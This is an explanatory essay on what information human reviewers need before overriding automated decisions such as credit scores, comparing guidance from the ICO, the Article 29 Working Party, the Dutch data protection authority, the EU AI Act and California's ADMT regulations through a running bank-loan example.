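# What a human reviewer needs to know before overriding an automated decision

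## What a reviewer does, and what there is to know

Banks, employers, public agencies and hospitals use computer systems to score, rank or flag people, and many have a staff member, the reviewer, check the result. The reviewer can confirm, change or reject it. Regulators usually call this human review or human oversight, and lawmakers increasingly require it where the decision has serious consequences. How much it achieves depends on what the reviewer knows about the case and the system.

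Suppose a woman applies on a bank's website to borrow £8,000. The bank's scoring system calculates a score of 480 from the facts on her application form, her repayment history from a credit reference agency and the last six months of her current account. The bank lends at 520 and above, so the system marks the application "refuse" and passes it to a loan officer. The score and the refusal are the system's output, a term that also covers flags, rankings, recommendations and provisional decisions. The facts used to calculate the score are the input data. The loan officer is the reviewer, and if he approves the loan despite the refusal, he overrides the output.

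### Before the decision or after it

If the loan officer looks at the case before the bank has told the applicant anything, and his view can still change what it will tell her, his part in the decision is called human involvement. If the system has already refused her online and she asks for a person to look again, his review is called human intervention. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns organisations not to confuse the two.

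The distinction matters legally because involvement determines which rules apply, and intervention is one of the things those rules require. EU and UK data protection law places special limits on "solely automated" decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, best known from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the automatic refusal of an online credit application has such an effect. If the loan officer's involvement is meaningful, the refusal is not solely automated and the limits do not apply. Otherwise, the bank must give the applicant information about the decision and let her put her side, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

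A bank therefore has a reason to present a weak review as a real one. In *Automated Decision Making*, a post for the ICO, Binns and Gallo warned that a decision is not exempt from Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

Timing also affects what information the officer is likely to have. The applicant initiates intervention after the bank has explained the refusal to her. She may send payslips or point out a mistake, and the ICO expects the reviewer to consider this together with the data that the system used. Involvement comes before she has heard anything, so the officer works from the bank's own records unless he contacts her. In the ICO's view, spot checks satisfy neither requirement. Checking only some refusals leaves the others with no human involvement, and intervention is a right that the affected person exercises herself.

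### Authority, competence, time and information

Regulators' lists of the conditions for a real review vary in length and wording, but four recur: the authority to change the outcome, the competence to judge it, enough time, and the necessary information. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) covers all four in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* and adds independence from pressure inside or outside the organisation.

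Sterz and colleagues give a more abstract list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and intentions that fit the role. They add that the epistemic access a person needs varies with the context, so the same review may be effective in one setting and not in another. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, builds on the paper in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS explains epistemic access as access to the information a reviewer needs to understand and evaluate the system's decisions.

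Reviewers may have formal authority to override a decision but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted job-seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to override a classification, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited doing so. A smaller obstacle, such as a lack of instructions, can have the same effect. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the March 2025 consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never had instructions for changing anything in the system. The AP published its final guidance that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper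 on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

According to the AP, a competent reviewer needs the knowledge and skill to make the decision itself and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm arrives at its results. Where no single person has both, the AP suggests a team. On time, the AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would mean reading about 21 pages a minute.

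Now suppose that the bank has met these first three conditions generously. Its loan officer may approve any loan up to £25,000, has twenty years' experience of lending, understands statistics and has the whole afternoon free. His screen displays the applicant's name and the word "refuse". Nothing there distinguishes her from anyone else whose application the system has marked the same way. If he confirms the refusal, he has added nothing to it. If he overrides it, he is guessing, and a habit of guessing would make the bank's lending worse wherever its scores have any predictive value. The free afternoon does not help him, because there is nothing to read. Give him a payslip from last month that shows a full salary, and he has something on which to use his experience, his time and his power to approve. (The reverse also holds, as the Dutch manager found: knowing that an alert is wrong achieves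 little for someone who cannot correct it.)

### Five kinds of information

The loan officer could know five kinds of things: the output and its meaning, the input data, outside facts, the decision criterion, and the system's record of errors. This grouping does not come from any of the regulators. It combines items from their longer lists and makes it easier to compare rules and cases from very different fields.

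A reviewer can learn very little from an output such as 480 alone. The AP gives the example of a risk score of 0.5, which is meaningless to a reviewer who knows neither its basis nor how it compares with other scores. The loan officer needs to know the scale, the cut-off and what the score predicts. Suppose 480 means that about one in eight past borrowers with similar records stopped repaying. That figure describes the group, and the applicant may differ from the group in ways that affect repayment. The ICO cautions in *What is ADM?* (2026) that predictions from profiles always carry a margin of error, and that a pattern true of much of the population may not be true of the individual. To help reviewers interpret an output, the EDPS recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adding a confidence score, which expresses how certain the system's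 result is, and a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasoning behind each decision.

The officer can check the input data for plain mistakes. The AP observes that a misplaced comma may make an ordinary amount so large that a fraud-detection system flags it, and that a person who sees the figure will quickly recognise the typing error. In the loan case, someone may have entered a monthly income of £2,400 as £240. The officer can catch this only if he sees the figure, and can be sure of it only if he also sees the payslip. The ICO therefore advises organisations to give the reviewer the "original facts" as well as the data that the system used. The AEPD also includes the procedures for collecting the data.

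Outside facts are facts about the case that the system did not use but that a reviewer may know or could find out. In one of the AP's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in later than his colleagues, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an empty address field can lead an algorithm to a wrong conclusion when the person has a protected address. The empty field is input data, but the reason for it is an outside fact. The system had our applicant's deposits, which showed four months of low income, but it had no record that she was on parental leave during those months. She has since returned to full pay.

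The officer may have to call the applicant to get outside facts, and the applicant may find the questions intrusive. Data protection law also restricts collecting unnecessary data and sensitive data such as health records. For these reasons, the AP accepts that a reviewer's freedom to add information can be limited.

The decision criterion is the rule or purpose that the decision should apply. The bank might want to know whether the applicant can repay without hardship, or whether lending to people like her is profitable, and a loan can meet only one of these criteria. The score only estimates the chance that she will stop repaying, so it settles neither question. Organisations may also announce one criterion and enforce another. In one of the AP's examples, an intermediary handles claims for insurers and instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

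The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions in human resources and credit, using one AI system designed to mitigate bias and one that was not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when no one had spelled those interests out. A loan officer without a clear criterion will probably fall back on what he thinks his employer wants.

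A reviewer also needs to know how often the system's outputs are wrong, and for which people. If the bank knows that its scores run too low for applicants with a recent gap in earnings, the officer should give this applicant's 480 less weight. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on the system's limits, with exercises built on known failures. It also recommends re-examining the arrangements for oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. A reviewer of refusals needs to know about mistaken refusals, but these are hard for a bank to count because it seldom finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can count its bad loans more easily because it finds out whether borrowers repaid.

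System information consists of what the output means, how the system produced it, and the system's record of errors. A reviewer can learn much of this in advance and reuse it, but has to find input data and outside facts again for each applicant.

### Having information and assessing it

A loan officer may have all five kinds of information open on his screen and click "confirm" after ten seconds without assessing them. To assess the information, he would have to work out what decision it supports and compare that with the output. The ICO treats giving the reviewer the data and requiring the reviewer to consider it as separate tasks for the organisation.

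Rubber-stamping means confirming an output without assessing whether it is right. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is a notorious example. A computer system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Officials were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, in theory had the power and understanding to override them. Many issued them without proper review, under internal targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

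Agreeing with the system does not prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. An officer may study the file and conclude that the refusal was right, so a low override rate would result from either a good system or inattentive staff. As better tests, the AP suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the system's output and then comparing the two, and the EDPS suggests planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

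Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Unlike rubber-stamping, it can affect a reviewer who is trying to do the job properly. The EDPS, drawing on a 2017 paper by Cummings about aviation, describes people who accept a computer's solution as correct and then disregard contradictory information or don't look for it, a tendency that time pressure can worsen. The loan officer might read the payslip and discount it, which is a failure of assessment. Or he might never ask for it, so the bias leaves him without access to it.

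The EDPS also describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate, even though they could see the images themselves. Explanations do not reliably prevent such errors. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants made less accurate choices when wrong recommendations came with limited but easily understood explanations. The AP also warns of the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust a system they know is more accurate than they are.

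Nobody expects the loan officer to consider everything. Too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, as the AP points out, and some algorithms draw on thousands of data points. Regulators therefore ask reviewers to consider the "relevant" information. Information is relevant if it could change which decision is right in the case at hand, given the decision criterion. But the rules seldom specify which information that is. European guidelines quoted by the AEPD tell the reviewer to consider "all the relevant data". The ICO refers to "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based", which leaves it unclear whether parental leave counts if it was not among the input data. The AEPD's own list is the fullest, and it ends with whatever data the reviewer considers necessary in the specific case. The AP says that its document is not a checklist and that the circumstances of each case are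 decisive. So the loan officer must consider the relevant information, but he has to work out for himself whether that includes the parental leave, an old unpaid phone bill or the system's error rate.

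## European law: from "all available" to "all relevant" data

The phrase "all the relevant data", which the AEPD quotes, comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party was a body of EU data protection regulators, which the European Data Protection Board replaced in May 2018. In an earlier draft, the Working Party asked reviewers to consider all the available data. The change affects what a bank has to show its loan officer, and how easily a regulator could check whether the bank had done so.

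### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Working Party read this as a general prohibition, which binds an organisation whether or not anyone invokes the right. It inferred this from Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, under which such decisions "should be allowed" in certain circumstances. The campaign group Privacy International supported this reading in its *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines* (2017), arguing that people often do not know that a system is profiling them and so cannot object. The EU's Court of Justice adopted the same reading in a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

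The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to a system if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Working Party interpreted "necessary" strictly, so an organisation cannot rely on the contract exception if it could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. It said an automated first sift may be necessary, for example, if an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and has no other practical way to find suitable candidates. If the decision involves sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

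A bank that fits none of the exceptions can use its scoring system only if the decision is not fully automated. The Working Party accepted that an organisation can meet this condition by significantly increasing human involvement in the decision. Whether the bank may use the system in this way then depends on the quality of the loan officer's review. The Working Party ruled out "fabricating human involvement", such as having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

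### How the Working Party changed its wording

Both the October 2017 draft of the *Guidelines* and the final text of February 2018 require oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Between the two versions, the regulators changed the remaining sentence of the description, which concerns the data that this person should consider.

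| | Draft, October 2017 | Final text, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement, before the decision takes effect | "all the available input and output data" | "all the relevant data" |
| Human intervention, after a solely automated decision | "all the relevant data", including anything the person affected adds | Unchanged |

The Working Party's draft already used "relevant", but only for review after a decision. The final text applies the same standard to both kinds of review. It also changes the term for review before a decision to "human involvement"; the draft had used "human intervention" for both kinds. The Working Party did not explain these changes. It may have wanted consistency, or it may have been responding to comments submitted by the deadline of 28 November 2017.

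Privacy International had objected to this sentence, saying that considering all available input and output data is "not always feasible" where organisations use big data analytics and machine learning. It added that even doing so would not be enough to demonstrate meaningful human involvement.

The objection about feasibility depends on how much data the system uses. The bank's system used six months of our applicant's current account, which a loan officer could read in perhaps half an hour. He could not read all the data for a system that draws on several thousand variables. The objection about sufficiency would hold even if he had unlimited time. He could read every transaction and the score of 480 and still not know that the applicant had been on parental leave, because neither the input nor the output records it. He also would not learn that the bank's scores are too low for people with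 a recent gap in earnings.

Privacy International proposed a different test, under which human intervention would count as meaningful only if the reviewer can determine whether the profile behind the decision is accurate, fair and not discriminatory. It argued that this requires reviewers with enough technical understanding to know how profiling goes wrong, and a system that is interpretable, auditable and explainable. It also asked whether a model that nobody can interpret always falls under Article 22, since nobody could review its output meaningfully. The Working Party did not take up that question in the final text.

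Changing "available" to "relevant" largely answered the objection about feasibility, because the loan officer can ignore data that could not affect the decision, such as what the applicant spends on coffee. It also partly answered the objection about sufficiency, because a fact can be relevant even if the system did not use it. The new wording fits better with an example in both versions of the guidelines, in which a decision is not solely automated because a person reviews a recommendation and "takes account of other factors". The draft's standard covered only input and output data, so it left out the other factors on which the example depended.

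But the new standard is harder to enforce. Under the draft's wording, "all the available input and output data", an inspector could have compared the fields that the scoring system used with those on the loan officer's screen and reported any that were missing. To apply "all the relevant data", she first has to decide what was relevant, and the bank will already have made its own decision about that when it designed the screen. A bank that displays only the score and the applicant's declared income would plainly have fallen short under the draft, but it can now claim that nothing else was relevant.

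The final wording also leaves it unclear how far a reviewer must go to find a fact that nobody has given him. For review after the decision, the Working Party mentions additional information from the person affected, so any payslips our applicant sends clearly count, but it doesn't mention such information for review before the decision. The loan officer may have to call her when he sees four months of unusually low income, or it may be enough to consider the relevant part of the file. And "data" is an awkward word for a system's error rate, so neither version clearly covers the understanding of errors that Privacy International wanted.

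The Working Party could have combined the two standards by giving reviewers access to all the input data and asking them to consider whatever was relevant, in that data or elsewhere. Full access matters because reviewers often can't tell whether a figure, such as a mistyped income, is relevant until they see it.

In the final text, the Working Party added a request that makes reviews easier to check. It asked organisations to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of a planned use of personal data. Adding a reviewer does not exempt an organisation from this assessment. The GDPR requires one for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people on which significant decisions are "based", and the Working Party took this to include decisions in which a person takes part. Lazcoz and de Hert (2023), in *Humans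 in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, call the requirement "crystal clear", in a passage that the AP quotes. Still, an assessment could record the degree and stage of the loan officer's involvement without mentioning what was on his screen.

### The Dutch authority's guidance

Seven years later, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) tried to fill in the detail in a March 2025 draft, which began by conceding that nobody had fully defined meaningful human intervention. The AP again quoted Lazcoz and de Hert, who consider a precise definition complicated but necessary and find that the few judgments from the Court of Justice and national courts do not make it easier. One of those judgments is an Amsterdam appeal court's 2023 ruling on Uber drivers. Despite its title, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, the draft is mainly about human involvement before a decision,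 though the AP considers its points relevant to review afterwards too.

The AP builds on the Working Party's sentence and resolves one of its ambiguities by stating that relevant data can include more than the algorithm processed, so outside facts count even before the decision. The AP also gives the reviewer a say in what is relevant, since he may judge whether to use the same data as the algorithm or take other factors into account. It warns that the decision could still count as solely automated if the organisation leaves no room for such judgements. By this standard, a bank risks breaching Article 22 if it shows its loan officer a score and a declared income but gives him no means of finding out more, however carefully he reads them.

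This follows from how the AP divides the work. Citing a 2020 paper by Binns, it assigns general patterns to algorithms and the circumstances of the individual case to people. An algorithm can check whether a job applicant has the required minimum years of experience, while judging the quality of writing in a cover letter generally takes a person. In a longer example, a delivery service's algorithm uses customer ratings to select complaints about couriers for further investigation. A reviewer reads the complaint itself and considers whether it is specific and serious enough, because a vague one may come from a customer who only wants to harass the courier. The reviewer adds something because she uses the text of the complaint and the algorithm used only the rating, so showing her more ratings would not help.

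The AP's examples of the misplaced comma, the empty address field and the dentist's appointment differ in how hard the relevant fact is to find. The misplaced comma is visible on the screen. The empty field is too, but the reviewer has to know about protected addresses and may have to ask whether this is one. The AP accepts that the reviewer sometimes has to contact the person to make sense of an unusual or missing entry. The dentist's appointment is not in the clocking-in data. The AP supposes that the reviewer "might quickly notice" it, but he can do so only if he has the worker's calendar or absence record, or if the worker mentioned it. The Working Party first proposed that reviewers consider all the available input and output data. A reviewer who did that would have caught the comma, seen the empty field without knowing why it was empty, and missed the appointment.

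The dentist's appointment also shows why the search for outside facts needs limits. An employer that collected everyone's medical appointments so that reviewers could explain the occasional late arrival would learn far more about its staff than it needed to. The AP therefore refers to data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires. It adds that further investigation can itself significantly affect the person.

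To deal with this, the AP suggests training reviewers on when further investigation is useful, how it affects the person, and what they can do instead of contacting them. A question about an oddity in one case is easier to justify than a form that asks everyone for the same extra facts. For example, the loan officer has much more reason to ask our applicant about her four months of low income than the bank has to ask every applicant about parental leave.

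An organisation may draw up a list of important factors for its reviewers, but the AP does not regard such a list as exhaustive and wants reviewers to have room to add factors of their own. (It also warns that considering more variables is not always better, because reviewers have biases of their own.) The AP supplies no list itself. It gives the organisation questions to answer, among them:

- Do reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and if not, can they get it?
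- Can they disregard, complete or correct the data in the algorithm?
- On what basis should they evaluate a decision, or go against the algorithm?
- Do they have access to the data that the algorithm used?
- Do they know how often the algorithm makes mistakes?

The question about access restores part of what the Working Party dropped in 2018, and the question about mistakes covers some of what Privacy International had asked for. But these are only questions, so a bank that answers "no" to both has not necessarily broken a rule.

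A bank that answers "yes" to everything may instead show the reviewer too much data, which the AP warns against. The AP asks which data the reviewer should see, but answers only that organisations must think carefully about this. That doesn't help a designer decide what to put on the loan officer's screen.

The AP gives more specific advice on how to present the data. People tend to hold on to what they see first, so a reviewer who first reads "potential fraudster" may interpret everything else in that light. A risk score in red can have a similar effect. If the screen sorts people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. The AP describes how the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. The ship's screen did not show the plane's speed, so the crew had to compare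 data by hand and do sums in their heads, on scrap paper or on a calculator. The data were available in the Working Party's original sense, but the crew could not readily use them.

Testing is a better way to choose the data than abstract reasoning. The AP recommends trying out a system with its reviewers before introducing it, to find out what knowledge they lack and which variables they think the algorithm is missing. If the bank's loan officers keep phoning applicants about gaps in their earnings during the trial, the bank has learned that the reason for a gap is often relevant. The AP also wants organisations to justify their choice of the data that reviewers use to decide. An inspector could compare a written justification with the reviewer's screen, which she could not do with only the phrase "all the relevant data".

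### What respondents wanted from the AP

The AP accepted comments until 6 April 2025 and summarised them, without names, in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The respondents, who included public bodies, foundations, companies, trade associations and academics, wanted clearer definitions, more legal interpretation and more practical examples. Several asked what legal status the document under consultation would have. Some also wanted to know which types of data are better suited to human assessment than to algorithmic decision-making, a question the AP had left for organisations to work out.

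Respondents also saw a problem with any selection of data for reviewers. People concentrate on the information in front of them and ignore what they do not know or remember, which can lead to hasty conclusions. Respondents called this the WYSIATI problem, for "what you see is all there is". If a bank gives its loan officer a tidy page headed "relevant information", he may be less likely to ask what is missing than if he had a messy file with an obvious gap. It might help if organisations explained to reviewers why they chose the data and the way of presenting them, as respondents suggested. If the loan officer knows that the page leaves out the reasons for changes in income, he can at least see that he may have to ask about them.

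According to the AP's summary, other respondents considered meaningful intervention impossible, regardless of selection and presentation, where nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in a way that people understand, as with some machine-learning systems that look for complex patterns. Privacy International had raised the same point as a question to the Working Party in 2017. But an opaque system rules out only some kinds of correction. The loan officer does not need to understand the scoring formula to see that someone has mistyped an income, or to learn that the applicant is back on full pay. He does need to understand it, or have good evidence about its errors, if he suspects that it treats a group of applicants unfairly.

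Some respondents thought that the reviewer should be involved earlier, instead of receiving a finished decision from an algorithm. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) argued in its submission that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". The word "informed" does not help an organisation decide what information to provide.

According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final guidance of 23 July 2025, reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs and have adequate AI literacy, a subject several respondents had raised. The AP kept the format of examples and questions. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP acknowledged that the guidance does not settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly. It promised further work on these concepts and on what organisations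 must tell the people affected.

*Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the AP's later draft on explanations. In the AP's view, an explanation should enable people to check the data and to exercise their rights to human intervention, to express their point of view and to challenge the decision. If the bank tells our applicant only that her score was too low, she has to guess what to send. If it tells her that four months of low income reduced her score, she knows to mention her parental leave. A good explanation can therefore get a relevant fact to the reviewer even if the bank did not anticipate it.

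The AP has also relied on the concept in its supervision of public bodies. The AP (2024) advised that these bodies may select people for checks automatically without specific legislation if they first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and if a person then assesses the case with meaningful intervention. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the AP (2025) set out requirements for a plan on such risk selection, including that selection should have significant consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention. The AP was concerned that the Dutch tax administration did not always provide this, or could not yet show that it did. An authority in that position has to show what its reviewers considered, but a set of open questions gives it no fixed standard to meet.

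### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much more specific, but about the system rather than the person the decision concerns. It regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Its rules on human oversight apply whether or not the decision is solely automated, unlike the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR.

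Article 13 sets out what the provider of a system, usually the company that developed it, must tell the organisation that uses it. The provider's instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups and give the information needed to interpret its output.

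Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The purpose of this oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (Article 14(2), quoted by the AP).

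Nearly all of this is system information. Under Article 13, the loan officer might learn that the bank's scores are too low for people with a recent gap in earnings, if the provider had tested for it. Neither article requires anyone to tell him why this applicant's earnings fell, or to give him her latest payslip. Under the Working Party's guidelines, by contrast, he should consider the payslip if it is relevant, but he may never learn how often the system is wrong.

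He needs both kinds of information. If he knows that the scores are less reliable for people like her, he has a reason to ask about the gap, which he might otherwise never ask about. Her answer then helps him judge whether her own score is too low.

The articles also leave the decision criterion to the bank. Even if a provider states that its system is intended to predict missed payments, the loan officer still needs to know whether the bank wants affordable loans or profitable ones. Information about the system also does not guarantee better decisions, as the antidepressant experiment showed.

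The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for credit scoring, recruitment and similar uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

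### The proposal to change Article 22

Article 22 itself could also change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second law, which the European Parliament's research service tracks in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission wanted to replace the prohibition with a statement of when solely automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, which would have removed much of the Working Party's strict necessity test. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

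Member states appear to have been unconvinced by the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February. In March, EDRi wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes appeared to have been removed from the Council's draft compromise. That draft was a negotiating text, and any change to the GDPR needs the agreement of both the Council and Parliament.

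The Commission's version would have affected when reviewers see a case, and so what they know about it. A bank that could rely on the contract exception could refuse an application without a loan officer looking at it first. The officer would see our applicant's case only if she asked for a person to review it, and he might learn about her parental leave only if she realised that it mattered.

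## California: information "relevant to make or change the decision"

The Working Party's phrase "all the relevant data" appears in guidance on applying Article 22. The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, has put a similar phrase into a binding regulation, where it helps determine which businesses must follow the rest of the rules. Those rules are part of the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and cover the use of "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT) for significant decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan, a flat, a university place, a job or medical care.

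### The test for human involvement

Under section 7001(e)(1), technology that processes personal information counts as ADMT if a business uses it to replace human decision-making, or uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". As the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains, involvement requires three things of the reviewer:

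- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer reviews and analyses the output and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision".
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the business is not using ADMT, so the ADMT rules do not apply. The National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception and notes that it spares companies burdensome compliance work. If the reviewer misses any of the requirements, the business must notify people before using the technology on them, let them opt out (with some exceptions), explain on request how it processed their information, and assess the risks.

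A business can largely deal with interpretation and authority in advance, through training and job descriptions, but the review has to take place in every case, and whether it is good enough depends on what was relevant in that case. A business with well-trained reviewers who can approve anyone may therefore still come under the rules because of something they did not look at. The definition covers a business whose employee looks at every case without the relevant information, even though the agency describes its target as the use of ADMT "without any human involvement".

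### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The agency first proposed a much broader definition in 2023. It covered any system that facilitates human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November*. Under that wording, the rules could have applied to a score that was only one of twenty factors a reviewer considered.

By March 2024, the agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* had limited the definition to technology that replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decision-making. "Substantially facilitates" meant using the technology's output as a "key factor" in a person's decision. The agency kept this wording in its formal proposal of 22 November 2024. *What Is ADMT*, an article by the human resources association SHRM, quotes the agency's example of a score that the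 reviewer uses as "a primary factor".

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also gave two examples involving spreadsheets. In the first, a business runs a regression analysis to find the characteristics its best managers share, then looks for them among junior employees to identify whom it will promote. The agency counted this as ADMT because it replaces a human decision. In the second, a manager uses a spreadsheet to total the scores each employee received from managers and colleagues, then decides whom to promote. The agency did not count this as ADMT.

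Business groups wanted a narrower scope. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in February that the California Privacy Protection Agency could let people opt out only of significant decisions made without human involvement. Another comment published by the agency traced the term "automated decisionmaking" to European law, where it refers to decisions based solely on automated processing.

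On 9 May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace" and added the test for human involvement. It said it was responding to comments, simplifying implementation and moving closer to privacy laws elsewhere. With its *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025), it added Colorado's Privacy Act Rules and a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice to the materials it relied on. It also deleted the spreadsheet examples as unnecessary.

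The board adopted the regulations by five votes to none on 24 July, after heavy lobbying from business, civil society and the governor, according to the IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, and its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as their effective date. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements on notice, opt-out and access.

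Under the November proposal, a regulator would have had to find out how much the output influenced the person who decided. A reviewer who studied the whole file but gave the score heavy weight would still have been using ADMT. Under the final text, which reflects the May change, the regulator has to find out what the reviewer knew, analysed and could change. A business can now follow the score in almost every case without coming under the rules, as long as an informed person reviews each one.

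### What commenters asked about "relevant"

The California Privacy Protection Agency invited comments on the revised definition until 2 June 2025. It summarised and answered them in its Final Statement of Reasons (*FSOR Appendix B*).

In twelve comments, which the agency answered together, commenters said the test for human involvement was too vague. They wanted to replace "relevant" with "necessary", arguing that relevance is subjective and businesses would apply it inconsistently. They added that a person might be unable to review all relevant information. They thought the agency should ask whether reviewers have the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, without requiring them to review each result. They also said it should be enough for a business to have a protocol on what information a decision needs.

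Other commenters feared that the test would be too easy to pass. Three comments warned that reviewers often lack the expertise to check an output and that automation bias would grow as AI became normal at work. They proposed that reviewers have enough time and resources, and that the relevant information include the developer's thorough description of how the technology reaches its decisions. Seven others warned that businesses would certify that they were exempt from the rules on the basis of "even glancing involvement" by a person, as they said employers had done to avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

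The agency did not change the test. It told the first group that "necessary" would not protect privacy better, and that the regulation has to work in many situations and industries. It added that the reviewer clearly does not have to review and analyse "all" information. It told the critics on the other side that the definition is a "clear performance-based standard" and that a business using ADMT cannot certify itself out of coverage, because doing so would violate the CCPA. It also said that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the time and resources the analysis requires. It did not respond to the suggestion that the developer provide a description.

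The agency's remark about "all" information can mean two things. If it meant all the information a business holds, the remark is true but unhelpful, since the regulation already limits the duty to what is relevant. If it meant all the *relevant* information, a reviewer may skip some of it, and nothing indicates which part. That reading also fits badly with the regulation's phrase "any other information that is relevant". The agency described its approach as consistent with the EU's, but the Working Party's guidelines there call for "all the relevant data".

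### Whether the criteria were clear enough

The agency had good reasons to prefer "relevant" to "necessary". A landlord can always reject an applicant based on a score alone, so he could argue that no other information is necessary. He could then ignore why an applicant once paid her rent late, even though the reason may well show that the score is misleading. A protocol could also leave out relevant information, because the business writes it before it knows what will be unusual about a case.

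A general list would also have been hard to write, because a hospital's reviewer and a landlord's reviewer need information that has little in common. California's health-insurance statute does specify what a reviewer must consider, but it covers only one kind of decision. Judges decide every day whether evidence is relevant, and they manage without a list. The words "to make or change the decision" also narrow the duty by excluding facts that could not affect the result.

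These are arguments for keeping the word, but commenters had also asked the agency to explain it. The agency could have done so with examples, as it had when it used the spreadsheets to illustrate its earlier definition. One example of a fact the reviewer had to consider and one of a fact the reviewer could ignore would have left the standard just as flexible.

The comparison with judges also has limits. In court, the parties argue about what is relevant, a judge decides, and the loser can often appeal. Under section 7001(e)(1), the business first decides what is relevant on its own, and it has a financial interest in the answer. If it concludes that its reviewers meet the test, it sends no ADMT notice, so the people affected may never learn that there was a score.

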